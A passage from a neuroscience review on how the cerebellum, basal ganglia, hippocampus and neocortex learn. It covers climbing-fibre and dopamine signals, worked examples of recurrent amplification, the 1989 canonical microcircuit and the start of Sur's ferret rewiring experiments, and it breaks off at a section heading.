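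Weaker synapses can produce a movement because Purkinje cells inhibit the cerebellar nuclei, the clusters of cells that send signals out of the cerebellum. Purkinje cells fire 50 to 70 times a second at rest. When a familiar pattern of parallel fibres excites a Purkinje cell less, its firing falls and the nuclei become active.

In eyeblink training, a mouse sees a light, and a fraction of a second later a puff of air hits its eye. Mossy fibres carry the signal from the light, and the puff excites climbing fibres. After several days the mouse closes its eye just before the puff is due. In *Climbing fibers provide essential instructive signals for associative learning*, Silva, Ramírez-Buriticá and colleagues (2024) replaced the puff with a laser that activated the climbing fibres directly. The laser hardly moved the eyelid, yet the mice learned to blink at the light. When the team lengthened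 the interval between light and laser from 300 to 500 milliseconds, the mice blinked later.

Silencing the climbing fibres, or even slightly reducing their signals, stopped learning completely. Silva and colleagues could also train mice by stimulating Purkinje cells directly, so other triggers are possible in a laboratory, but learning from a real air puff depended on the climbing fibres. Few theories of learning in the neocortex have such direct support.

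The rule explains only part of cerebellar learning, since researchers have found many other kinds of synaptic change in the cerebellum. *Gating of neural error signals during motor learning* describes how the state of the circuit can determine whether a climbing-fibre signal causes any learning. In *Principles of operation of a cerebellar learning circuit*, Herzfeld, Hall and colleagues (2020) used monkeys' eye movements to argue that learning happens in two stages. The outer sheet learns and forgets quickly, and its output then guides a more lasting change in the nuclei.

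### Dopamine and the prediction of reward

Climbing fibres can give each Purkinje cell its own correction, but animals often get much less specific feedback. A monkey that finds fruit after searching several branches gets one reward, with no indication of which move led to it. Learning from such rewards is called reinforcement learning, and most accounts of it in the brain involve the basal ganglia.

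The neocortex excites the striatum, the main input region of the basal ganglia. At rest, the output cells of the basal ganglia fire constantly and inhibit parts of the thalamus and brainstem. Some striatal cells silence these output cells, which allows an action to proceed. Others act through a longer pathway and have the opposite effect. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain send branching axons throughout the striatum, and the dopamine they release changes the strength of recently active synapses from the cortex. On the usual account, a burst of dopamine makes whatever the animal has just done more likely in the same situation.

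Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague explained when such bursts occur in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997). Schultz had recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys that received drops of juice. When the juice came without warning, the neurons fired a burst. Once the monkeys had learned that a cue preceded the juice, the burst followed the cue, and the juice had no effect. If no juice followed the cue, firing dropped at about the time the juice was due.

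Neurons that simply registered reward would have responded to the juice every time. Schultz, Dayan and Montague showed that the recordings resembled the prediction error in temporal-difference learning, a method from computer science:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V is the future reward the animal expects in a given situation. The error δ is the difference between what the animal gets (the immediate reward r plus the value of the next situation) and what it expected, V(now). The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. After each step, the animal adds a fraction of δ to V(now).

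Suppose a tone always comes one step before a drop of juice worth 1, γ is 0.9, and the animal adds half of each error to its value estimate. The tone comes at unpredictable moments, so the value of waiting for it can be set at 0.

| Trial | Value of the tone beforehand | Error when the tone sounds | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
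| Third | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.25 |
| After long training | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Trained, juice withheld | 1 | 0.9 | −1 |

On the second trial, for instance, the error at the tone is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and the error at the juice is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. Over training, the error moves from the juice to the tone, and it turns negative when the juice doesn't come, matching the pattern of the neurons' firing.

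Recordings that match an equation do not prove that dopamine causes learning. Better evidence came in 2013, when Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons at the moment of an expected reward. The rats then learned about a redundant cue that they would normally have ignored. The exact formula is still disputed. In 2022, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued that the temporal-difference rule fits dopamine release in mice less well than a rule that works backwards from a reward to its likely causes.

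V can apply to any situation the rest of the brain can represent, because the equation has no terms specific to juice or movement. The basal ganglia form loops with prefrontal and emotional regions as well as motor ones.

### Why a fast memory needs a slow partner

Conditioning usually takes many trials, but people can remember a conversation after having it once. Henry Molaison, a patient known for decades as HM, lost this ability after surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, to treat epilepsy. He could hold information in mind for a few minutes but formed no lasting memories of new events. Yet he improved from day to day at tracing a shape in a mirror, which suggests that skills depend on other circuits.

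In 1971 Marr proposed that the hippocampus is a temporary store. He estimated that it took in at most one event a second, or about 100,000 a day, and passed them to the neocortex overnight to be sorted into categories. In the modern version of the circuit, signals from the neocortex pass through the neighbouring entorhinal cortex to the dentate gyrus, then to CA3, and return to the neocortex by way of CA1. The dentate gyrus has many small granule cells and, like the granule cells of the cerebellum, it makes similar patterns less alike. CA3 cells excite one another, and the synapses between cells that fire together grow stronger. When part of a stored pattern reappears, those connections bring back the rest.

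Willshaw and colleagues describe experiments that separate the two steps. One team deleted a receptor from the CA3 cells of mice. Synapses need this receptor in order to change. The mice could find a hidden platform in a pool when all the usual landmarks were visible, but had trouble when most of the landmarks were gone. Another team removed the receptor from the dentate gyrus. Those mice learned to fear a place where they had received a shock, but could not tell it apart from a similar place.

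In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (1995), James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly gave a reason for the brain to have two learning systems, even though the hippocampus stores things so well. A network that generalises well uses the same connections for many related facts, so it can apply what it has learned about robins to a bird that is new to it. But because the connections are shared, learning a new fact quickly can damage old ones.

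A toy network predicts whether an animal flies by adding one weight for "bird" to another for the species. It has learned that birds fly, so the "bird" weight is 1 and the species weights are 0. When it is given a penguin, it predicts 1 instead of 0 and corrects the error by lowering both active weights by 0.5. The prediction for penguins is now correct, but the prediction for canaries has fallen from 1 to 0.5. If penguins and canaries alternate, the weights gradually settle at values that are right for both. McClelland and colleagues found the same problem in a larger network that had to learn about penguins after other animals, and solved it the same way, by mixing penguins with the other animals during training. On their theory, the hippocampus stores a new event at once, in a pattern that overlaps little with others, and replays it so that the neocortex can learn it slowly among older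 memories.

The theory has lasted, with amendments. Researchers no longer think that memories move wholesale out of the hippocampus. According to Willshaw and colleagues, the neocortex records events in parallel with the hippocampus, and exchanges between the two stabilise some of the neocortical traces. New facts can also become stable memories much faster than the original theory suggested if they fit existing knowledge. Marr also wrongly assumed that the hippocampus inherits its patterns from the neocortex. The hippocampus has place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular spot, and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex has grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced points across an area. Researchers have since applied the mathematics of grid cells to tasks involving abstract concepts, so this spatial system may have wider uses.

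### Doya's division and how it has fared

Until the 1990s, textbooks usually described the cerebellum and basal ganglia as movement structures. In a 1999 paper, *What Are the Computations of the Cerebellum, the Basal Ganglia and the Cerebral Cortex?*, the computational neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed classifying them, along with the cerebral cortex, by how they learn. He suggested that the cerebellum specialises in supervised learning, in which an error signal shows how the output should change, and the basal ganglia in reinforcement learning, guided by the reward signals that dopamine carries. The cerebral cortex, in his proposal, specialises in unsupervised learning, which finds regularities in the input without corrections or rewards. Marr's work had partly anticipated this division, as Sejnowski had already described Marr's cerebellar model as supervised and his neocortical model as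 unsupervised.

Doya's scheme allows every structure to contribute to thought as well as movement, and the eyeblink and dopamine experiments fit it well. *A theory of cerebellar learning as spike-based reinforcement learning in continuous time* describes a simulation that also fits it well, in which a detailed model of the cerebellum could handle supervised learning and control tasks but failed at reinforcement learning and complex recognition.

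Recordings from climbing fibres complicate the supervised account of cerebellar learning. In one study that Diedrichsen and McDougle discuss, rodents learned arbitrary links between images and actions, and their climbing fibres responded to predicted, unexpected and missing rewards. *Classical conditioning drives learned reward prediction signals in climbing fibers* also points to reward signals that a theory of movement errors cannot easily explain. A more serious problem for the supervised account is that many of these signals occur after both good and bad surprises, so they give little information about what to change.

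*Dynamic organization of cerebellar climbing fiber response and synchrony* reports that, in mice learning when to respond to a cue and when to hold back, most climbing-fibre activity reduced to four components: the timing of movement, errors in the task, reward, and the suppression of wrong responses. In *Predictive reward-prediction errors of climbing fiber inputs integrate modular reinforcement learning*, Hoang, Tsutsumi and colleagues (2025) propose that the cerebellum combines reinforcement with supervised learning. The theory of spike-based learning goes further and treats the cerebellum as a reinforcement learner in its own right.

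The label "unsupervised" is also a problem for the cortex, because dopamine reaches much of the neocortex and the term covers many possible learning rules, including those of predictive coding, in which the cortex learns by predicting its own input. The systems also do not learn in isolation. *Cerebellar climbing fibers impact experience-dependent plasticity in the mouse primary somatosensory cortex* (Silbaugh, Koster and Hansel, 2025) shows that activity in a cerebellar pathway can affect how the neocortex changes with experience. The original scheme has no place for the hippocampus, because the hippocampus is distinguished by how fast it learns and how little its memories overlap.

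So Doya's division is a good guide to the best-understood training signal in each structure, but not to everything the structure can do.

### A universal cerebellar transform?

If uniform structure suggested a general-purpose processor, the cerebellum would be a stronger candidate than the neocortex. Tyrrell and Willshaw (1992), who built a computer model of part of the cerebellum to test Marr's theory, considered its anatomy the most regular of any brain region. In brain scans, its fine structure varies little compared with that of the neocortex, which differs from area to area according to function.

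The cerebellum is also involved in more than movement. In *Functional boundaries in the human cerebellum revealed by a multi-domain task battery*, King, Hernandez-Castillo and colleagues scanned 24 people during 26 motor, cognitive and social tasks and mapped which parts of the cerebellum responded. Later maps include regions for language, working memory, social thought and imagination. Nearly every area of the neocortex appears to have a corresponding region in the cerebellum, and those linked to planning and self-control are unusually large.

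These observations led to the idea of a universal cerebellar transform, that the cerebellum does the same thing to every signal, whether it concerns movement or language. Its supporters suggest that the cerebellum coordinates thought in the way it coordinates movement. There is some support for this idea in other animals. The cerebellum, or part of it, has independently become unusually large in weakly electric fish, bats, elephants, dolphins and large-brained birds. The same circuit seems to have been useful for electric sensing, echolocation and control of a trunk.

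Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Diedrichsen and McDougle point out, the scanner signal in the cerebellum mostly reflects incoming mossy-fibre activity and local processing, with little contribution from the output cells. A region with a stronger signal during a language task may only be receiving a copy of neocortical activity. Patients with cerebellar damage provide a better test. The damage can impair thinking, sometimes without obvious movement problems, but the effects are often subtle. In mice, disturbing cerebellar output interferes with the neural activity that prepares a movement without preventing the movement itself. It also disrupts decisions that require weighing evidence.

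It is harder to say what the universal transform is. The claim that the cerebellum coordinates thought is too vague to test. A more precise suggestion, that it supplies finely timed predictions, works well for blinking and for some speech and social behaviour. It works less well for the cerebellum's role in hunger and thirst, where exact timing seems not to matter, or in keeping a plan in mind for seconds. Researchers have also found that cells and wiring differ between parts of the cerebellum, and different parts may act on the neocortex through different patterns of connection.

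*Universal Transform or Multiple Functionality* (2019) describes the alternative, that the same basic circuit serves different functions in different loops. Diedrichsen and McDougle now recommend studying one loop at a time. They argue that if the loops share a principle, it will emerge from the data.

A universal cerebellar transform is most plausible at a low level, where each Purkinje cell learns to predict the activity of its climbing fibre from that of its parallel fibres. This doesn't explain what the prediction contributes to a sentence or a decision. The cerebellum has a very regular structure and a well-tested learning rule, yet after more than fifty years researchers still don't agree on what it does for thinking. The neocortex is less regular and its learning rules are less certain, so its function is even harder to infer from its uniformity.

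### Growing up without a cerebellum

A few people are born with almost no cerebellum. In 2015 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman whose scans showed fluid where her cerebellum should have been. She could not stand without help until she was four, speak intelligibly until she was six, or walk until she was seven. As an adult she walked unsteadily and slurred her words slightly, but she understood speech, and she was married with a daughter.

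Older accounts of people who moved normally without a cerebellum are unreliable. The anatomist Mitchell Glickstein reviewed them in 1994 and found marked movement problems in every case with adequate clinical records. The known cases are few, and many involve other brain abnormalities, so it is difficult to attribute a person's problems with thinking to the missing cerebellum alone. They do show that someone can acquire language and live an independent social life without the structure that holds most of the brain's neurons, though their delayed development shows that the cerebellum normally helps.

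The effects of damage to the cerebellum around birth support the same conclusion. Diedrichsen and McDougle report that such damage can severely affect movement, language and thought, and that it makes a diagnosis of autism much more likely. Children who have part of the cerebellum removed sometimes stop speaking for a time, whereas similar damage in adults has milder effects on speech and thought. After damage to the language areas of the neocortex, by contrast, children recover better than adults.

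One explanation is that the cerebellum helps train neocortical circuits during childhood, after which they can work largely without it. This cannot be the cerebellum's only role, because damage to its motor regions makes movement clumsy at any age.

### Specialised by subject or by kind of learning

Subject matter is a poor way to distinguish these structures. The cerebellum and basal ganglia both exchange signals with regions of the neocortex concerned with movement, planning and emotion, and the hippocampus stores events of every sort. The structures do handle some kinds of information more than others. In adults, cerebellar damage most obviously impairs movement, a disproportionately small part of the cerebellum serves the visual system, and the hippocampus is unusually good at representing places. The circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem that regulate hunger or breathing fit the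 ordinary meaning of "specialised" much better.

They differ more sharply in how they learn, although Doya's distinctions were too neat. The cerebellum can learn to predict a signal from the inferior olive, but it depends on that signal. The basal ganglia can learn which actions lead to reward, provided that other regions supply information about the situation and dopamine neurons signal the difference between expected and actual reward. The hippocampus can store an event after a single exposure, but because it keeps events separate, it is badly suited to finding what they have in common.

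Marr and McClelland both gave the neocortex the job of finding what events have in common. That job is the best reason in this work for treating the neocortex as special. Uniform wiring and a wide range of subjects do not distinguish it, because the cerebellum has both. The job also makes the neocortex depend on other brain structures. In McClelland's theory, a neocortex without a hippocampus would either learn new things slowly or damage what it already knew.

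## The first canonical microcircuit, from 1989

Marr had started with a job for the neocortex and tried to deduce a circuit that could do it. In *A Canonical Microcircuit for Neocortex* (1989), Douglas, Martin and Whitteridge at Oxford instead recorded from inside neurons in cat V1 and looked for the simplest circuit that would produce the same signals. They cited the cell counts by Rockel and colleagues as one reason others had proposed that a basic circuit is repeated many times in every area.

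### What a pulse does to a cortical neuron

The team anaesthetised and paralysed cats, then inserted fine glass pipettes into single neurons in V1 to measure the voltage across each cell's membrane. Excitation moves this voltage towards the threshold at which the cell fires, and inhibition usually moves it away. The recordings therefore showed both the cell's firing and signals too weak to make it fire.

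After mapping each cell's receptive field, the team sent brief electrical pulses into the optic radiation, the bundle of fibres that runs from the thalamus to V1, and averaged the cell's response over as many as 32 pulses. A pulse activates many fibres at once, which no natural scene does. But the response to a pulse is easier to analyse, and pulses work in any area, including areas where nobody knows the natural stimulus.

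All 53 cells gave the same basic response: a short phase of excitation, then 100 to 200 milliseconds of inhibition that completely stopped the cell's spontaneous firing. The team injected a stain where possible and recovered 20 cells whose shape and layer they could identify. In the nine from the superficial layers (2 and 3), the inhibition peaked after about 109 milliseconds on average. In the 11 from the deep layers (5 and 6), it took only 27.5 milliseconds. The superficial cells also showed more marked excitation before the inhibition. The timing depended on a cell's layer but was unrelated to its type of receptive field.

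### Three average cells

Douglas and colleagues first tried a model with two populations, one of excitatory pyramidal cells and one of inhibitory cells, with thalamic input to both. A single average cell stood for each population, and its output was a firing rate, with no separate impulses. The effect of one population on another depended on three numbers multiplied together:

- the firing rate of the sending population
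- a coupling strength, which combined the sender's share of the receiving cell's synapses with the average effect of one synapse
- the gap between the receiving cell's voltage and the level towards which that type of synapse pushes it.

After a short delay, the receiving cell's voltage began to change at a speed set by the properties of its membrane. Above a threshold, the cell fired faster as its voltage rose.

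The model needed two kinds of inhibition, because GABA acts on two kinds of receptor. Inhibition through GABA-A receptors starts early and ends soon, while inhibition through GABA-B receptors builds up slowly and lasts much longer. The slower kind explains how a brief pulse could silence a cell for up to 200 milliseconds.

With these parts, a model with two populations could reproduce the general response but not the difference between superficial and deep cells. So the team divided the pyramidal cells into superficial and deep populations, and gave the deep one weaker thalamic input. They had not stained any spiny stellate cells, the excitatory cells of layer 4 that lack a pyramidal cell's long upward dendrite. They assumed that these cells belonged with the superficial population, partly because they send much of their output there.

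The expanded model reproduced both patterns when GABA-A inhibition was four times stronger on the deep cells than on the superficial ones, with GABA-B inhibition equal on both. Other arrangements fitted much worse. On a personal computer of the time, the model took 30 seconds to simulate 400 milliseconds of cortical activity.

The good fit is weak evidence by itself, because the team chose the number of populations and the coupling strengths by comparing the model with these same recordings. A better test was to change something in the cortex and see whether the model changed in the same way.

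### Tests with drugs

For this test, the team attached extra barrels to the recording pipette and released drugs onto the cell they were recording from. In the model, they changed only the inhibition of a small subset of cells.

Bicuculline blocks GABA-A receptors. In both the model and a real deep cell, blocking them increased the excitation that followed a pulse but did not remove the late inhibition, which depends on GABA-B receptors. Baclofen, which activates GABA-B receptors, moved the voltage of a superficial cell away from its firing threshold and made the early excitation stand out more, and the model reproduced both effects.

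The timing of the extra excitation was more informative. In the model, the response to a pulse begins with a small signal directly from the thalamus, followed by a second wave that arrives through other cortical cells. Bicuculline greatly enlarged the later part of the real response and left the earliest part almost unchanged. Since the drug acted mainly on the recorded cell, it probably uncovered excitation from other cortical cells that fast inhibition normally cancels, rather than creating new excitation.

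From these results Douglas and colleagues concluded that the thalamus starts the response, but that most of the excitation reaching any cortical neuron comes from other cortical neurons. They also concluded that excitation and inhibition always arrive together, and that both last too long for the cortex to rely on the exact timing of individual inputs. The conclusion about timing goes furthest beyond the evidence, because a long response to an electrical shock doesn't show how precisely the cortex handles ordinary signals.

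All of this evidence came from one area of one species, so the word "canonical" was a prediction about the rest of the neocortex. The team suggested testing it by applying the same pulse to the fibres entering another area and comparing the responses. Similar responses would suggest a similar basic circuit.

Physiologists had already seen excitation followed by long inhibition in other areas, but this is weak evidence that they share the microcircuit. Almost any tissue in which excitatory cells excite both one another and inhibitory cells could respond to a shock this way, however its layers are arranged. Finding the same difference in timing between superficial and deep cells would be much stronger evidence.

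### How a loop amplifies a weak input

The idea that lasted longest from the 1989 paper is recurrent amplification, in which cortical cells strengthen a small input by exciting one another.

Suppose the thalamus gives a group of cortical cells 10 units of excitation, and every unit of activity in the group produces another 0.8 units through the cells' connections with one another. The original 10 units produce 8 more, those 8 produce 6.4, and so on. The additions shrink each time, and the total approaches 50. Once it has settled, the response consists of the input plus 0.8 times the response itself, which rearranges to:

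response = input / (1 − loop gain)

The loop gain here is 0.8, so the response is 10 / 0.2 = 50, or five times the input. The loop supplies 40 of the 50 units, or 0.8 of the output. This matches *Recurrent neuronal circuits in the neocortex*, a short 2007 review by Douglas and Martin, which defines loop gain as the fraction of the output due to feedback.

| Loop gain | Response to an input of 10 | Amount supplied by the loop |
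|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 90 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 190 |
| 1 or more | grows without limit | grows without limit |

A strong amplifier is therefore always close to becoming unstable. Raising the gain from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the response, and at 1 the activity never settles.

Inhibition keeps strong excitatory connections from driving activity up without limit. If each unit of activity produced 2 more units of excitation, an input of 10 would grow to 30, then 70, then 150. If the same activity also drives inhibitory cells, and these remove 1.2 units for every unit of activity, the net gain is 2 − 1.2 = 0.8. The response then settles at 50, provided the inhibition keeps pace with the activity. If the inhibition weakened from 1.2 to 1, the net gain would reach 1 and activity would keep climbing.

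A neuron's maximum firing rate would eventually stop this growth even without inhibition. But Douglas and Martin point out that active cortical neurons usually fire far below their maximum, so something in the circuit must limit their firing sooner.

In 1989 most models of the cortex passed excitation forward from one stage to the next. Douglas, Koch and colleagues wrote in *Recurrent excitation in neocortical circuits* (1995) that this was still true six years later. They described how populations of neurons in cat visual cortex could use feedback to amplify their input while keeping their firing proportional to the strength of the stimulus. The formula also has this property, because doubling the input doubles the response as long as the gain stays fixed.

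### How few synapses come from the thalamus

Amplification would explain the puzzling fact that the thalamus provides very few of the synapses in V1, even in layer 4, where most of its fibres end. In 1976 Simon LeVay and Charles Gilbert put the thalamic share of layer 4 synapses in the cat at 28 percent. LeVay later repeated the experiment with a different tracer and found 5 percent, which agreed with estimates from other methods. In *Mapping the Matrix*, Douglas and Martin (2007) give a consensus figure of about 5 percent of the excitatory synapses in layer 4, and attribute the high estimate to technical problems with the first tracer. Elsewhere they give a range of 5 to 10 percent for cats and monkeys. Most of the other excitatory synapses come from pyramidal cells in layer 6 and from other spiny stellate cells.

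Thalamic synapses aren't strong enough to make up for their small number. Douglas and Martin reported in their 2004 review that a single thalamic connection changes a cell's voltage by at most about twice as much as a connection from a neighbouring spiny stellate cell. But local synapses are 10 or 20 times as numerous.

*Mapping the Matrix* also suggests why having so few thalamic synapses might benefit the cortex. A spiny stellate cell has just over 4,000 excitatory synapses. In a detailed simulation without inhibition, about 100 thalamic synapses acting together could make the cell fire. If the thalamus supplies 5 percent of the synapses, the cell has about 200 thalamic synapses, and half must be active at once. If it supplied 28 percent, the cell would have about 1,100, and fewer than a tenth would be enough. The cell would then fire for lines at almost any angle, whereas real cells in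 V1 are selective. On this argument, the thalamus provides just enough excitation to start a response to the right stimulus, and the loops amplify it.

The thalamic share is also small outside the visual system. *Sensing and processing whisker deflections in rodents*, a review, reports that about 85 percent of synaptic contacts in layer 4 of the whisker area come from within the cortex. It describes layer 4 as helping to amplify the thalamic signal, but also gives another reason why so few synapses can have such a large effect. Although each thalamic synapse there is only slightly more effective than a cortical one, many thalamic fibres fire at the same moment. The two explanations are compatible, because synchrony could start a response and cortical loops could then amplify it, but counting synapses can't show how much each contributes.

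Recordings from pairs of connected cells give more direct support. According to *Fast Recruitment of Recurrent Inhibition in the Cat Visual Cortex*, earlier studies of layer 4 had found that excitatory synapses were moderately strong and variable, while inhibitory synapses were highly reliable. A circuit with strong excitatory loops would need reliable inhibition.

### Choosing between inputs

An amplifier that treats every signal alike would also amplify noise. In their 2007 review, Douglas and Martin argued that the same loops can select some signals and suppress others. They used a standard model network in which excitatory cells excite themselves and their neighbours, and all drive a shared inhibitory cell. Each cell is silent until its input exceeds a threshold, then responds in proportion to the excess.

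A network with two excitatory cells, A and B, shows how selection works. A receives an input of 10 and B receives 8. On each round, a cell's new activity is its input, plus 1.2 times its own previous activity, minus 0.6 times the sum of both cells' previous activity. Activity cannot fall below zero.

| Round | Cell A | Cell B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 8 |
| 1 | 11.2 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 12.6 | 5.4 |
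| 3 | 14.4 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 18.9 | 0 |
| Final | 25 | 0 |

The shared inhibition stops both cells' activity from rising together. But each cell excites itself with a gain above 1, so the small difference between them grows until B falls silent. With B silent, A's net gain is 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6, which is stable, and A settles at 10 / (1 − 0.6) = 25. The brief instability turns a slight advantage into a clear decision, which modellers call winner-take-all.

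A larger network whose excitatory connections favour a particular pattern can amplify the parts of a noisy input that match that pattern and suppress the rest. A signal from another cortical area could also raise the gain for one part of the network, which Douglas and Martin suggested as a mechanism for attention.

Selection of this kind may be a computation that all cortical areas share, which is a more specific claim than that they all add up weighted inputs. In 2007, though, the evidence for it came mostly from simplified models. Douglas and Martin had gone further in their 2004 review, proposing as a tentative hypothesis that the superficial layers converge on an interpretation of the input while layer 5 selects the output.

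Neither the 1989 circuit nor the two-cell example includes a learning rule. The modeller set the connection strengths in both.

### From a sketch to a wiring map

In 1991 Douglas and Martin published a fuller account of their recordings and model. Its title, *A functional microcircuit for cat visual cortex*, was more modest than the 1989 paper's. They argued that the thalamic signal is too brief to account for the sustained excitation in cortical cells, so that excitation must come from within the cortex. The 1991 diagram kept the three populations, and *Mapping the Matrix* reprinted it 16 years later as the canonical cortical circuit.

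A diagram with three populations shows which groups are connected but not how many synapses each connection contains. Binzegger, Douglas and Martin (2004), in *A quantitative map of the circuit of cat primary visual cortex*, tried to estimate these numbers. They reconstructed 39 neurons and thalamic fibres in three dimensions and measured how their dendrites and synapse-forming swellings were distributed across the layers. They then searched the literature for the number of cells of each type.

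No method could identify the source of every synapse directly, so they assumed that each cell type supplies synapses in proportion to its share of the swellings in a layer. If one type provides 20 percent of the excitatory swellings in a layer, it should provide 20 percent of the excitatory synapses on every dendrite there. This assumption ignores any preference one cell type has for another, but its predictions for the spiny stellate cells of layer 4 came close to counts made with an electron microscope.

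The map contained a few strong excitatory projections and many weak ones, each of which might supply only a few percent of a neuron's excitatory synapses. Most strikingly, superficial pyramidal cells get nearly 70 percent of their excitatory input from each other, so a cell in layer 2 or 3 is especially likely to excite a neighbour that excites it in return. Recurrent amplification requires this kind of connection.

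The known cells and thalamic fibres in the map left 90 percent of the synapses in layer 1 and 40 percent of those in layer 6 unexplained. In layer 6, the shortfall was about 3,000 synapses per pyramidal cell. Binzegger and his co-authors called the unexplained synapses "dark matter". Many probably come from other cortical areas and structures below the cortex, which the map had left out. Douglas and Martin doubted that these sources would be enough, because tracing studies in monkeys had found that more than 80 percent of the neurons projecting to a given point in the cortex lie in the same area as that point.

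*Dynamics of neocortical networks*, a review that calls the 1989 study a landmark, points out that even a complete map of this kind would omit the strength of each synapse.

### Evidence from other areas

To explain what they meant by "canonical", Douglas and Martin compared cortical areas in *Mapping the Matrix* (2007) to languages that differ on the surface but can be translated into one another. On their view, someone who understood one area could expect to understand the next. They contrasted this with the view that the cortex is a set of special-purpose modules, each with its own circuitry.

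"A Canonical Microcircuit for Neocortex" relied on several comparisons, as well as the routes between layers that anatomists had traced in auditory, motor and whisker cortex. In one pair of experiments, anatomists made a narrow cut through monkey cortex and mapped the fibres that degenerated around it. The pattern of damage was very similar in V1 and primary motor cortex, although these areas look about as different as any two in the neocortex.

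Jennifer Lund and colleagues also compared the sideways connections of the superficial layers in different areas of macaque cortex. They injected similar amounts of tracer into visual, somatosensory, motor and prefrontal areas, and each time the tracer spread to a ring of separate patches around the injection. The size of the patches varied between areas, but the distance between them was always roughly twice their width. Cats and tree shrews had the same arrangement in visual cortex but rats did not, so this feature may be common to many areas but not to all mammals.

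The proportions of the main cell classes were also similar. *Neocortex*, a 2004 textbook chapter by Douglas, Markram and Martin, puts pyramidal cells at about 70 percent of neurons and inhibitory cells at about 20 percent in all cortical areas. The proportion of synapses of the type that inhibitory cells form was even more consistent in one comparison, at 11.5 percent in part of the human temporal lobe and 10.7 percent in the hindlimb area of rat somatosensory cortex. However, broad classes can hide differences within them. Douglas and Martin's own 2004 review reports that one chemically defined group makes up 14 percent of inhibitory cells in macaque V1 but 45 percent in prefrontal cortex.

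They regarded such differences as variations on the same basic circuit. In macaque V1, for example, anatomists had distinguished eight kinds of layer 6 pyramidal cell, but Douglas and Martin saw these as elaborations of two basic types found in cats and rats. They argued that where an area needs to keep more streams of information apart, evolution divides a layer into thinner layers and repeats the usual connections in each. This is plausible for V1, but it makes the claim harder to refute, because almost any difference can count as an elaboration unless someone has said in advance which connections must stay the same.

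In 2007 Jakob Heinzle, Klaus Hepp and Martin tested the circuit's generality in a simulation. They took the quantitative circuit from cat V1, made a few modifications, and used it to model the frontal eye fields, a prefrontal area that helps control where a monkey looks. The model could perform that area's operations, which Douglas and Martin described as an important demonstration of generality. The simulation shows that one wiring plan can support two very different functions, but since the model's circuit came from the cat, it doesn't show that the frontal eye fields are wired like cat V1.

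Only measurements from the frontal eye fields could settle that. In 2007, according to *Mapping the Matrix*, nobody had attempted for any other cortical area an accounting of synapses like the one for cat V1. Even the cat's circuit diagram was incomplete. In *A strong direct link from the layer 3/4 border to layer 6*, Martin and Sägesser (2024) reported a substantial connection in cat V1 that bypasses layer 5, the usual step on the way to layer 6. They also wrote that neuroscientists still lacked even a provisional circuit diagram for mouse V1.

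## Visual input to the auditory cortex and the genetic map of areas, 1988 to 2001

Researchers lacked wiring diagrams for most cortical areas, but they could test whether two areas work alike by giving one the other's input. If A1 contains the same circuit as V1, it should be able to make some use of signals from the eye. Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT tried this in ferrets from the late 1980s. The results were also relevant to a dispute among developmental biologists about why cortical areas differ.

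### Protomap and protocortex

In 1988 Pasko Rakic proposed that the embryonic brain contains a protomap of the cortex. On this view, the dividing cells that produce cortical neurons already differ by position and pass these differences on to the neurons, so genes mark out the areas before any input arrives. In 1989 Dennis O'Leary proposed instead that the cortex begins as a protocortex, a sheet that is much the same everywhere, and that outside influences, above all fibres growing in from the thalamus, then make its areas different. *Spatial transcriptomics reveals human cortical layer and area specification* still presents these as the two models of how areas form.

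O'Leary's view fits better with a general-purpose cortex, since it implies that A1 could have become visual cortex if the right fibres had reached it. But the dispute was about where the differences between areas come from, and we can't infer from either answer what the areas compute. They could all run the same algorithm even if genes marked them out, or run different ones even if they developed from a uniform sheet.

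Some of the evidence came from transplanting developing cortex to a different place in another animal's brain. Sur (2015), in *Cortical Development*, reviews the results in rats. Visual cortex moved into the somatosensory area accepted fibres from the somatosensory part of the thalamus and formed barrels, as the whisker area normally does. This worked well only before about the 16th day of gestation, because later grafts were already committed to the visual part of the thalamus.

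Outputs became fixed sooner. When researchers moved cortex from the back of the brain to the front on day 12, it could send fibres to the spinal cord, as the cortex around it did. Cortex moved on day 14 sent them to the tectum, part of the midbrain, as it would have in its original place. So the connections of a rat's cortex are flexible at first but lose much of that flexibility within days. These experiments were mostly about anatomy and did not show whether a transplanted piece processed signals as its neighbours did.

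### Rerouting the eye

Sur's group left the cortex in place and changed its input. The method grew out of work on hamsters. According to *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness*, Gerald Schneider had found that damaging part of the midbrain at birth made axons from the eye grow into places where they normally form few or no connections. Douglas Frost, in hamsters, and Sur, in ferrets, then steered these axons into the auditory or somatosensory thalamus by also cutting its usual sensory input.

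In a normal ferret, axons from the eye go to the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a part of the thalamus that projects to V1. They also go to the superior colliculus, a visual structure in the midbrain. Signals from the ear pass through the midbrain to a different part of the thalamus, the medial geniculate nucleus (MGN), which projects to A1. The surgery changes this arrangement in four steps.

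1. One day after birth, the surgeon destroys the superior colliculus, so many of the axons growing from the eye lose one of their main targets.
2. The surgeon also cuts the fibres that carry sound signals to the MGN, which leaves its neurons short of input.
3. Axons from the eye grow into the MGN and form synapses there.
4. The MGN sends its own fibres to A1, as it does in any ferret, and A1 develops with signals from the eye.

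Ferrets suit this experiment because they are born so immature that, on the day of the operation, the fibres from the thalamus are still beneath the cortex and have not grown into it. The surgeon does not touch A1 or the fibres that supply it. Those fibres still come from their usual source, and the main change is in the pattern of activity they carry.

### What A1 did with visual signals

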